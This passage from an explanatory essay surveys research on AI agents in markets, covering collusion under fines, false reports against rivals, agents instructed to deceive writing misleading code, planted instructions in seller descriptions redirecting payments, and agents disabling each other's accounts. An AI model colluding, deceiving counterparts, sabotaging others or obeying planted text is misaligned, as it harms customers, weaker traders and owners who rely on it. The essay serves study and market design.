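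In one condition, the agents had no rules about collusion, and in another, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, a program checked the public record of each firm's production for signs of market division. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. Each condition had 90 runs, covering three models paired with themselves and with each other.

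| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Under the ban, the number of runs with severe collusion fell from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance. Penalties reduced it to 5. On the paper's collusion scale from 0 to 4, the ban lowered the average for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the average for all six combinations of models.

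A 35% fine takes 630 from a firm earning 1,800. To cancel a gain of 356 a round, the program would have to impose that fine in at least 56% of rounds. At the 100% rate, 20% of rounds would be enough. Raising the rate therefore allows the program to deter collusion with less frequent fines. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and turned down 244 other suspensions because the firms had not colluded for long enough in a row.

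This is strong evidence that the third condition as a whole worked better than a ban, but weaker evidence that the fines made the difference, because agents in that condition also read a notice every round about their status and the penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test the notices without the fines. An agent that is told every round that it is under review may change its behavior even without a penalty, as the experiments on observation suggest.

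The program also penalised the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. A pair of firms might learn to make just enough of each other's product to avoid detection while keeping prices high, and the paper acknowledges that fixed thresholds encourage this. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines probably account for some of that, so the fall doesn't measure how much customers saved.

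Enforcement was unusually easy because every firm's output was public. A marketplace could make prices public too, but that would not reveal an invented bidder. The study is also limited to collusion between firms in similar positions. The weaker party was their customers, who were not agents.

### Who pays to punish

In the study of a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, a program outside the market imposed the punishments, so the firms didn't have to pay for enforcement. Without an outside authority, agents would have to punish each other, and each might prefer to let others pay for it.

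Early work on shared resources, such as the 2024 simulation GovSim, left punishment out. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models in GovSim used up the common resource they were harvesting, despite good intentions. The paper's experiment let agents pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some or all of them into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven contributed everything, each finished the round with 12 more tokens than if nobody contributed. But an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so it did better by contributing nothing.

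Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from its target.

If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18 tokens, so free-riding leaves it worse off. If only five do, it loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead.

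| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
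| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, and it sometimes wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so it helps the group only if it changes somebody's behaviour. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and still had no free-riders, so actual punishment can't explain much of its cooperation. The agents also chose their own groups, and the more cooperative ones may simply have preferred the group with sanctions.

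*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives more direct evidence on this. Adding a punishment stage to such a game makes people contribute more, but it produced no gain among language-model agents of any size tested. Some models punished the agents that contributed most. People sometimes do this out of revenge, but in the models, punishment received in one round had almost no relation to punishment given in the next. Where the pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Software converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, so some of these punishments could be misreadings.

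Agents also seem reluctant to set up systems for punishing each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have, and in 30 runs they never proposed that members pay to punish each other. An overseer or the simulation itself would impose every penalty they suggested. Peer punishment did appear when the researchers let rules evolve instead.

The agents' preference for an overseer seems sensible. A marketplace that wants reliable sanctions should probably pay for them itself, for instance out of its fees, rather than rely on traders to volunteer. Otherwise a weak agent that has just lost money to a cheat would also have to pay to punish the cheat.

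### False accusations

Asking agents only to report each other takes fewer resources, but agents can also use reports to attack their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* using three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished from a shared lake. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds and had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest system, a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

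Half of the agents were disposed to misbehave. In some runs, the researchers had trained these agents on bad medical advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the simulations. In others, they gave the agents aggressive instructions. The agents trained on bad advice and code broke the rules more often than the well-trained agents and, in the social media and chatbot simulations, filed many false reports against competitors. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, agents with the same training filed mostly accurate reports, probably because a rival's overfishing hurts everyone who fishes, whereas removing any rival helps an agent that competes for votes.

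Instructions to win at all costs produced only a modest rise in false reports in the first two simulations. In the third, they led to so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways of checking reports, using a small language model as a verifier. They scored each system by comparing how well it removes rule-breakers with how often it removes agents that kept the rules. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The table shows each system's worst and best scores across 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent.

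| Response to a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Remove the accused if the verifier agrees | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| The same, but remove the accuser if the verifier disagrees | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Check reports according to the accusers' reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false accusers works very well against agents that file false reports all the time. It works badly when good agents make occasional mistakes, because it punishes those just as harshly. The systems based on reputation never remove an agent for a false report. They only give its later reports less weight, using the formula

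reputation = (2 + correct reports) / (3 + correct reports + penalty points).

The verifier looks at an accused agent once the reputations of its accusers add up to two-thirds, the reputation of a single newcomer. In the simpler version, each false report adds one penalty point, so an agent can keep a fairly good reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. In the version with growing penalties, the first false report might add 3 points, the second 6 and the third 9.

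| Agent's record | Reputation with one point per false report | Reputation with growing penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 correct, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 10 correct, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Growing penalties gave the most reliable results, coming first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In 8 of them, growing penalties also took less of the verifier's time than checking every report.

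The scores measure whether sanctions were applied to the right agents, not whether the threat of removal made agents behave better. A system could score highly by removing many rule-breakers while the rest behaved as before. The researchers also divided agents into good and bad, but many real agents would probably be honest until they had a good opportunity to cheat.

### Sanctions that fall on the weak

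None of these experiments gave agents unequal abilities and then let the stronger ones use sanctions against the weaker. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, good and bad agents came from the same base model, and in the public-goods game, every participant had the same number of tokens. The results are about cooperation in general, though their rules would probably affect weaker agents differently.

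A weak agent is more likely to make an honest mistake about who cheated it. Under growing penalties, two such mistakes lower its reputation to 0.17. Four agents with that record would then have to report the same cheat before the verifier looked at the case. A rule meant to stop false accusations could therefore leave the agents that most need protection unable to get their reports investigated. A stronger agent could also safely cheat them if it knew whose reports no longer counted.

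Fines have a similar problem. The minimum fine in the Cournot study was $200, which is about 11% of a round's profit for a firm earning $1,800. A firm earning $300 would have to pay 67% because of this minimum, although the lowest rate was supposed to be 35%. This mattered little between two similar firms, but a marketplace with large and small traders would fine the small ones at nearly twice the intended rate.

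When agents have to buy punishments, richer agents can punish more. At the prices in the public-goods game, an agent with 20 tokens to spare can take 60 from others, while an agent with 2 can take only 6. The richer agent could use this advantage to discourage complaints. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few bad agents threaten competitors or try to get others to file reports with them, but this was rare, and they did not study whether these tactics worked.

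Collective decisions can also go wrong. DeepMind recommends that agents choose some rules together, but most of its 100 agents had noticed no cheating. If the 24 that reported cheating and the 14 that cheated had called for a vote on whom to expel, the other 62 would have decided the result, perhaps by siding with whichever group argued better. The vote to remove an agent in Emergence World is hard to judge for similar reasons.

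### New names and distant owners

All the reputation systems assume that an agent keeps its name. An agent with ten correct and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.07, but if it could come back under a new name, its reputation would return to 0.67 and its report alone could trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt did not test this, because removed agents never returned in their simulations. The two firms in the Cournot study also kept their identities throughout. In the public-goods game, agents got new labels every round, so others could punish a free-rider straight away but could not recognize it in later rounds. That is closer to a market where agents can change names, but the study has no version with permanent labels for comparison.

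It is also unclear whether penalties would affect the people behind the agents. The fines in the Cournot study reduced a simulated firm's profit and had no effect on any owner. The agents responded to a penalty that appeared in their prompts, but a real penalty might do nothing if the agent is never told about it and the owner never pays.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, modelled how owners choose their agents, but without sanctions. They prompted three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write either selfish strategies or strategies that served the group for three games, and to turn them into code. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and one of these two attitudes, then compared results with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user if the other's results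 were better. The table gives the total payoff after about 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0% is the worst possible and 100% the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pool | 65% | 4% |
| Reaching a target to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Small groups seem to have done better at harvesting than small models did in GovSim, although the games differ too much for a direct comparison. In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games. A user copied a peer doing better by a tenth of the possible range with a probability of 52%, compared with 50% for a peer doing equally well, but this small difference was apparently enough over many rounds of copying. Real users may switch more slowly because of habit or cost, and Willis and colleagues present their results as a warning about risks, not a forecast.

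The strategies in this simulation were fixed once written, so agents could not have learned from fines. Fines could still have made selfish agents less profitable, so that fewer owners chose them. In the game with a common pool, an agent that keeps its unit instead of contributing gains 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Fines would have to average at least that much per refusal to remove the incentive, so large groups need heavier or more frequent fines. Players in these games saw only how many others had cooperated, so nobody could have known whom to fine.

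## Changing the environment

A market's operators can change its rules so that exploiting a weaker party earns little or nothing, even when they can't tell whom to fine. Stock exchanges have the most experience with this because they have spent years trying to protect slower traders from faster ones.

### Removing the reward for speed

In a race to an outdated price, the loser is usually slower by only a few millionths of a second. Such small differences rarely matter in a frequent batch auction, where the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. Suppose a slow program tries to cancel an offer to sell shares, and its cancellation arrives 10 millionths of a second after a faster program's order to buy them. In continuous trading, the cancellation comes too late, but in a batch auction it comes too late only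 if an interval ends between the two messages, which would happen about once in 10,000 races.

Traders would then compete on price instead of speed, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), but major exchanges had not yet adopted the idea. Most of the evidence therefore comes from calculations, such as Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of how much eliminating races would save. Another study, cited in *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025), used Euronext data and concluded that auctions often work better than continuous trading.

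Exchanges have been more willing to try speed bumps, which are short delays in processing orders. An asymmetric speed bump may delay only orders that accept someone else's posted price (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023, *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*). This gives a slower trader who posted a price time to cancel it.

The results are mixed. Zhu (2022) found that a delay of 350 millionths of a second on the American exchange IEX improved overall market quality, while a delay on NYSE American made little difference. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) found that an asymmetric delay introduced by the derivatives exchange Eurex in 2019 made it easier to trade there without moving the price. The study used trades in French share options and a difference-in-difference design, which compares the change after a new rule with the change over the same period where the rule didn't apply. According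 to the consultancy Greenwich, Canada's regulator studied an asymmetric delay on TSX Alpha and found no harm to trading costs across the market, but slightly higher costs on TSX Alpha itself. The exchange had also introduced minimum order sizes, so the study could not isolate the effect of the delay.

Rain provided another test by disrupting the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which the fastest traders use. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites a study that found trading conditions improved when it rained. No exchange or trader chooses the weather, so this is fairly good evidence that a little less speed can help. But as Baldauf and Mollner (2019) point out in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, most studies associate faster trading with a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, which benefits ordinary investors.

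Speed bumps also have drawbacks. Some traders told FIA (2019), a trade body for the futures industry, that the delays make markets more complicated, and asked why an exchange should slow down some types of message and not others. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed an asymmetric delay in 2017, but the American regulator did not approve it, in Greenwich's view largely because it would have discriminated against one group of traders. Eurex says its own delay suits only some products, mainly those whose prices follow another market.

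On blockchains, bots can exploit orders that they see before the orders take effect. Sending orders privately seems to help. Private orders on Ethereum suffered far fewer sandwich attacks than public ones, although some of that difference may be due to the kind of trader who uses private channels. Traders who send orders privately also have to trust an intermediary, and the auctions that handle some private orders may have leaked them to bots.

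Batching could make seeing the order useless. If the exchange had settled every order in that block at one price, including both of the bot's orders in the RATO trade, the bot would have made nothing and lost its fees. It could still have held the tokens until a later block, but it would have risked a fall in the price. Whoever assembled the batch could also have favoured some traders by leaving out others' orders.

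Making blocks more frequent is another option. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites work showing that faster blocks reduce the losses of traders who post prices, because a smaller fraction of blocks offers an arbitrage opportunity. However, a faster market may also be worth attacking more often, and the paper does not measure the size of that effect.

### Search, offers and advertising

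A delay of 350 millionths of a second makes no difference to language-model agents, which take seconds to reply, but being first can still give them an advantage. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market for Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% in the condition where it was least biased, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some conditions.

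A business with a slow agent would lose customers in such a market even if it had the best price. The marketplace could prevent this with what is effectively a batch auction, collecting offers for, say, 60 seconds and then showing them all together in random order. A customer choosing a contractor would hardly notice the wait. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but they did test how agents choose from a list of three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, so a shared deadline would probably work for them. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time in one market and 67% in the other. For such an agent, random order would only spread the advantage among businesses, and the customer would still not get the best offer.

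These models are now old, but newer evidence suggests that weak models still have this problem. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and showed them each choice in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, mostly chose based on the hotels themselves. The models saw all the options at once, so we can't tell from this test whether newer agents still take the first offer that arrives.

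The design of a marketplace also determines how many options an agent sees. In *Magentic Marketplace*, longer lists made customers worse off, although in bargaining theory an extra supplier can only help the buyer. The paper measured the value customers got from a purchase minus what they paid, counting a purchase as having value only if it met all their requirements. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, this measure fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and having more unsuitable businesses on the list made a bad early offer more likely.

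Agents did much better when the marketplace gave them a short list of the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Alternatives therefore protect a weak agent only if it can find and compare them, and a marketplace can do much of that work for it.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put tricks in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or made up reviews, some warned of food poisoning at other restaurants, and some planted text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. Planted instructions often redirected all of these three models' payments to the dishonest business.

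Milder advertising also influences agents' choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered agents two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. This price difference measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. For each of six types of added text, agents chose the product with the text at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the text's value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. The most valuable type would let a seller charge about $21 more for $100 headphones.

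Such a premium isn't always exploitation, since a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is useful information if true. But the researchers also compared two statements that mean the same thing, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and the first earned one of the largest premiums. The main model in this test was GPT-4o, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

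A marketplace could check sales figures before showing them, state returns in a standard form, and remove text that looks like instructions. Honest sellers should welcome these measures. Earlier work cited by Buecheler and colleagues found that one seller can gain by planting text to influence AI search assistants, but as more sellers do it, the assistants recommend every product less often.

The marketplace could go further and allocate the goods itself. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) simulates shopping agents competing for ten products, with one unit of each available. Under random allocation, 50.3% of agents ended up worse off than if they had made no deal. A mechanism based on the agents' preferences reduced this to 15.6%. Random allocation is a weak baseline, though, and the paper warns against assuming that agents report their preferences truthfully. If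 they don't, an agent that is better at misreporting could gain at the expense of an honest one.

### Programs that the other side can read

An agent can also make its promises believable by letting others read the program that will carry them out. Game theorists study this in open-source games, where each player submits a program and each program can read the other before it acts.

The two shops that sell each other spare stock could cooperate even if they traded only once. One shop submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and cheats otherwise. The other shop does best by submitting the same program. Both then cooperate and earn 3 each, instead of the 1 each would get from mutual cheating. If either shop changed its program, the other's program would cheat, leaving the shop that changed with at most 1. Neither shop gains by changing, so theorists call this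 pair of programs a program equilibrium. The shops need no reputations, fines or future dealings to cooperate. Demanding an exact copy is impractical because even two honest programs usually differ, so real agents would have to judge what unfamiliar code will do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do that. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. They also repeated the test with every name in the code scrambled, which removed most hints about its purpose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned before answering.

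| Model | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Scrambling barely affected the two stronger models but lowered the scores of the two weaker ones by 10 to 13 points. An agent could therefore publish its code, as the rules required, but mislead weaker partners by making it hard to read.

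In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other, then rewrote them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some were told to earn as much as possible without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to earn as much as possible by any means, and some to deceive when it was advantageous. The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they often used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. GPT-4o identified exploitation attempts and feints partly from each agent's description of its own strategy, which the opponent could not see.

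Deceptive agents and agents that simply maximised their own score both took advantage of the cooperative ones, to a degree that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as moderate. The researchers also modelled what would happen if more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could last. In a more complex game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the score-maximising agents displaced both other types.

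All these agents ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how a weak author would do against a strong one. The strong author may well exploit the weak one. Reid and colleagues describe a strategy in which one agent finds a flaw in another and bases its plan on exploiting it, and published code makes flaws easier to find.

Code can also reveal a bargaining position. Suppose the toner buyer's program accepts any price up to $60 when the shelf is empty. A seller that reads this code has no reason to offer $45. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, suppliers did best when they knew the purchaser's limit.

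One solution is to publish only the part of the program that makes a promise, such as a rule that sends payment as soon as the goods arrive. Reid and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and cryptographic proofs, which can show that an agent has enough money without disclosing its balance. Both could help a weak party make credible promises without revealing how desperate it is. But they work only for things a program can check, and a program can't easily check whether a rival bidder exists. Publishing code also does little good if a language model makes the decisions, because people can't read a model's internal numbers the way they read a short program.

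### Protecting the weaker side

Other measures try to protect weaker agents directly. Researchers have tested few of them on language-model agents.

| Measure | What it could prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to capable models | Losses from poor bargaining | Partly tested, by changing one side's model |
| Disclosure of each agent's model and owner | Lies that nobody can trace | Proposed |
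| Price benchmarks | Prices far above the usual level | Proposed |
| Escrow | Paying for goods that never arrive | Common among people, untested here |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large bad deals | Proposed |
| Separate permissions on shared computers | Lockouts and sabotage | Standard in computer security, untested here |

Equal access to the stronger model would have helped people who had the weaker one in Project Deal, but the benefit depends on the agent's role. In the supply-chain negotiations against GPT-5.2, a better model would have helped a weak seller much more than a weak buyer. A better model also doesn't fix a lack of stock. If a marketplace gave everyone the same model, the copies might recognise each other and collude against customers.

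If both sides disclosed their models, an owner facing a much better one might hire a better agent or decline to haggle. But the stronger side would also learn that it faces a weaker model, and could exploit that. Kireyev estimated how much models would pay for one more point in a hotel's review score, at a typical price of $250 a night. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, would pay $500. A hotel that knew Nano was booking could raise its price without losing the sale. It therefore seems safer to tell the marketplace who owns an agent, so that it knows whom to hold responsible, than to tell the other side which model the agent uses.

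A price benchmark gives a weak agent some of the information it lacks. The marketplace could show what the same goods sold for last week, or require the owner's approval for any purchase at more than 20% above that price. In the toner case, a benchmark of $20 would at least have alerted the owner to the $45 price. The benchmark is less useful for unusual goods, and a seller who sets it can inflate it. Public prices also help sellers coordinate, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game.

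With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so a seller can't profit by taking payment and sending nothing. Holding the money for a few days after delivery could also have helped Bonnie, the vending-machine customer who never got her promised $3.50. Escrow doesn't affect a high price that both sides accepted, and someone still has to settle claims that the goods are faulty.

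Human approval is useful mainly for large deals. Reid and colleagues recommend it before an agent commits to anything irreversible or valuable, although this slows the agent down. An owner who must approve purchases over $500 will see a $1,800 order for forty cartridges at $45 each, but not forty separate orders for one cartridge. The limit should therefore apply to total spending. Reid and colleagues also give the example of a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking the limit again just before closing the deal would prevent this.

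They also suggest a cooling-off period during which either owner can cancel the deal. The weaker side could then get out without having to prove that anybody lied. But a shop that needs toner this weekend can't wait long, and a seller that might lose the sale will charge more to cover the risk.

Separate permissions are probably the most reliable of these measures, because they don't depend on an agent's judgment. In the conflict over the Python program, agents disabled each other's accounts. If each agent could change only its own copy of the program, it couldn't do that and would have little reason to. But agents with separate permissions can't easily work on the same files or repair each other's mistakes. Barriers can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so Reid and colleagues recommend having testers try to break out before deployment.

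### Names, records and responsibility

Who can add these protections depends on who runs the environment. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, markets where several organisations follow agreed rules, and the open internet, where no authority covers everyone. An owner can set spending limits on their own, but shared records need an agreement between organisations. On the open internet, an owner can do little more than treat every unknown agent as a possible enemy.

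In a market with agreed rules, each company could sign a record of what its agents did and add it to a log that nobody can secretly alter. A signed record can still be false, but if the toner seller has to log every bid when it arrives, it can't invent a $44 bid without also forging a log entry, which an inspector could check with the supposed bidder.

Such records are useful only if they show which agents share an owner. Security researchers traced over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people. An owner with many agents can have them praise one another. Suppose a seller has one genuine complaint and creates nine false customers who report excellent service. A buyer's agent then sees 90% approval. If the marketplace ties each agent to a verified owner, it can ignore the nine false reports and show only the complaint. Verification reduces owners' privacy, however, because it may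 require official documents or a phone number.

Even honest reports can mislead, because language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise an agent's history. Reid and colleagues say that no reputation system in use solves both this problem and false identities. In identity systems, a credential is also hard to withdraw once many others rely on it. Payment companies have gone furthest in practice. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. This helps establish who authorised a payment, but not whether the seller's agent lied to get it.

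The law generally holds a person or company, not the agent, liable for harm an agent causes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its website's chatbot gave a customer. A California law in effect since January 2026 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Such rules give owners a reason to control their agents, but they don't settle how one company's agent must treat another's. Reid and colleagues note that many regulations rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how these apply to agents. Difficult cases include harm caused by many agents that each behaved reasonably, and an agent that keeps running after it has lost its owner.

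A simple rule would make owners return whatever their agents gain by deception, even if the owners never intended the deception. The toner seller would have to return the $1,000 if its agent had made up a bidder, and the buyer would not have to prove what the owner knew. The rule would remove the profit only from lies that somebody discovers, so it would still depend on good records.

### Competition and the power of platforms

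All this protection costs money, which large companies can more easily afford. Suppose identity checks and signed records cost a marketplace $50,000 a year. That comes to 5 cents a deal for a marketplace with a million deals a year, but $5 a deal for one with 10,000, which is far too much for a $12 item. Strict rules could drive out small marketplaces and leave weak agents with fewer places to trade, which would hurt their bargaining position.

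A marketplace that ranks offers or picks the short list also becomes a strong party. Five models in Kireyev's test nearly always took the first hotel, so whoever controlled the order would control at least 88% of their bookings. The platform could sell the top position or give it to its own products. Similarly, a company that issues identities to agents might refuse them to competitors' agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites, as a model for a more neutral identity service. Nobody has yet built a widely trusted one for agents.

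Protective rules could also weaken the incentive to improve. If a marketplace gave every buyer the same share of the gains, owners would have little reason to pay for a better agent, gather information or keep spare stock. This is a good argument against fixing how parties split the gains, but a weaker one against making sellers tell the truth or preventing agents from locking each other out. Nobody benefits when sellers compete to make up convincing bidders. Limits on speed are harder to judge, because faster trading has probably made markets cheaper in some ways, but being first by a few millionths of a second adds very little.

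Rules that restrain the platform as well as the traders are probably the best place to start. Showing offers together in random order takes little effort, leaves sellers free to compete on price and quality, and prevents the platform from choosing who comes first. Outsiders can also check that the order is random. If ten sellers submit identical offers, each should appear first in about a tenth of searches, and sellers that pay the platform for advertising should not appear first more often than the others.
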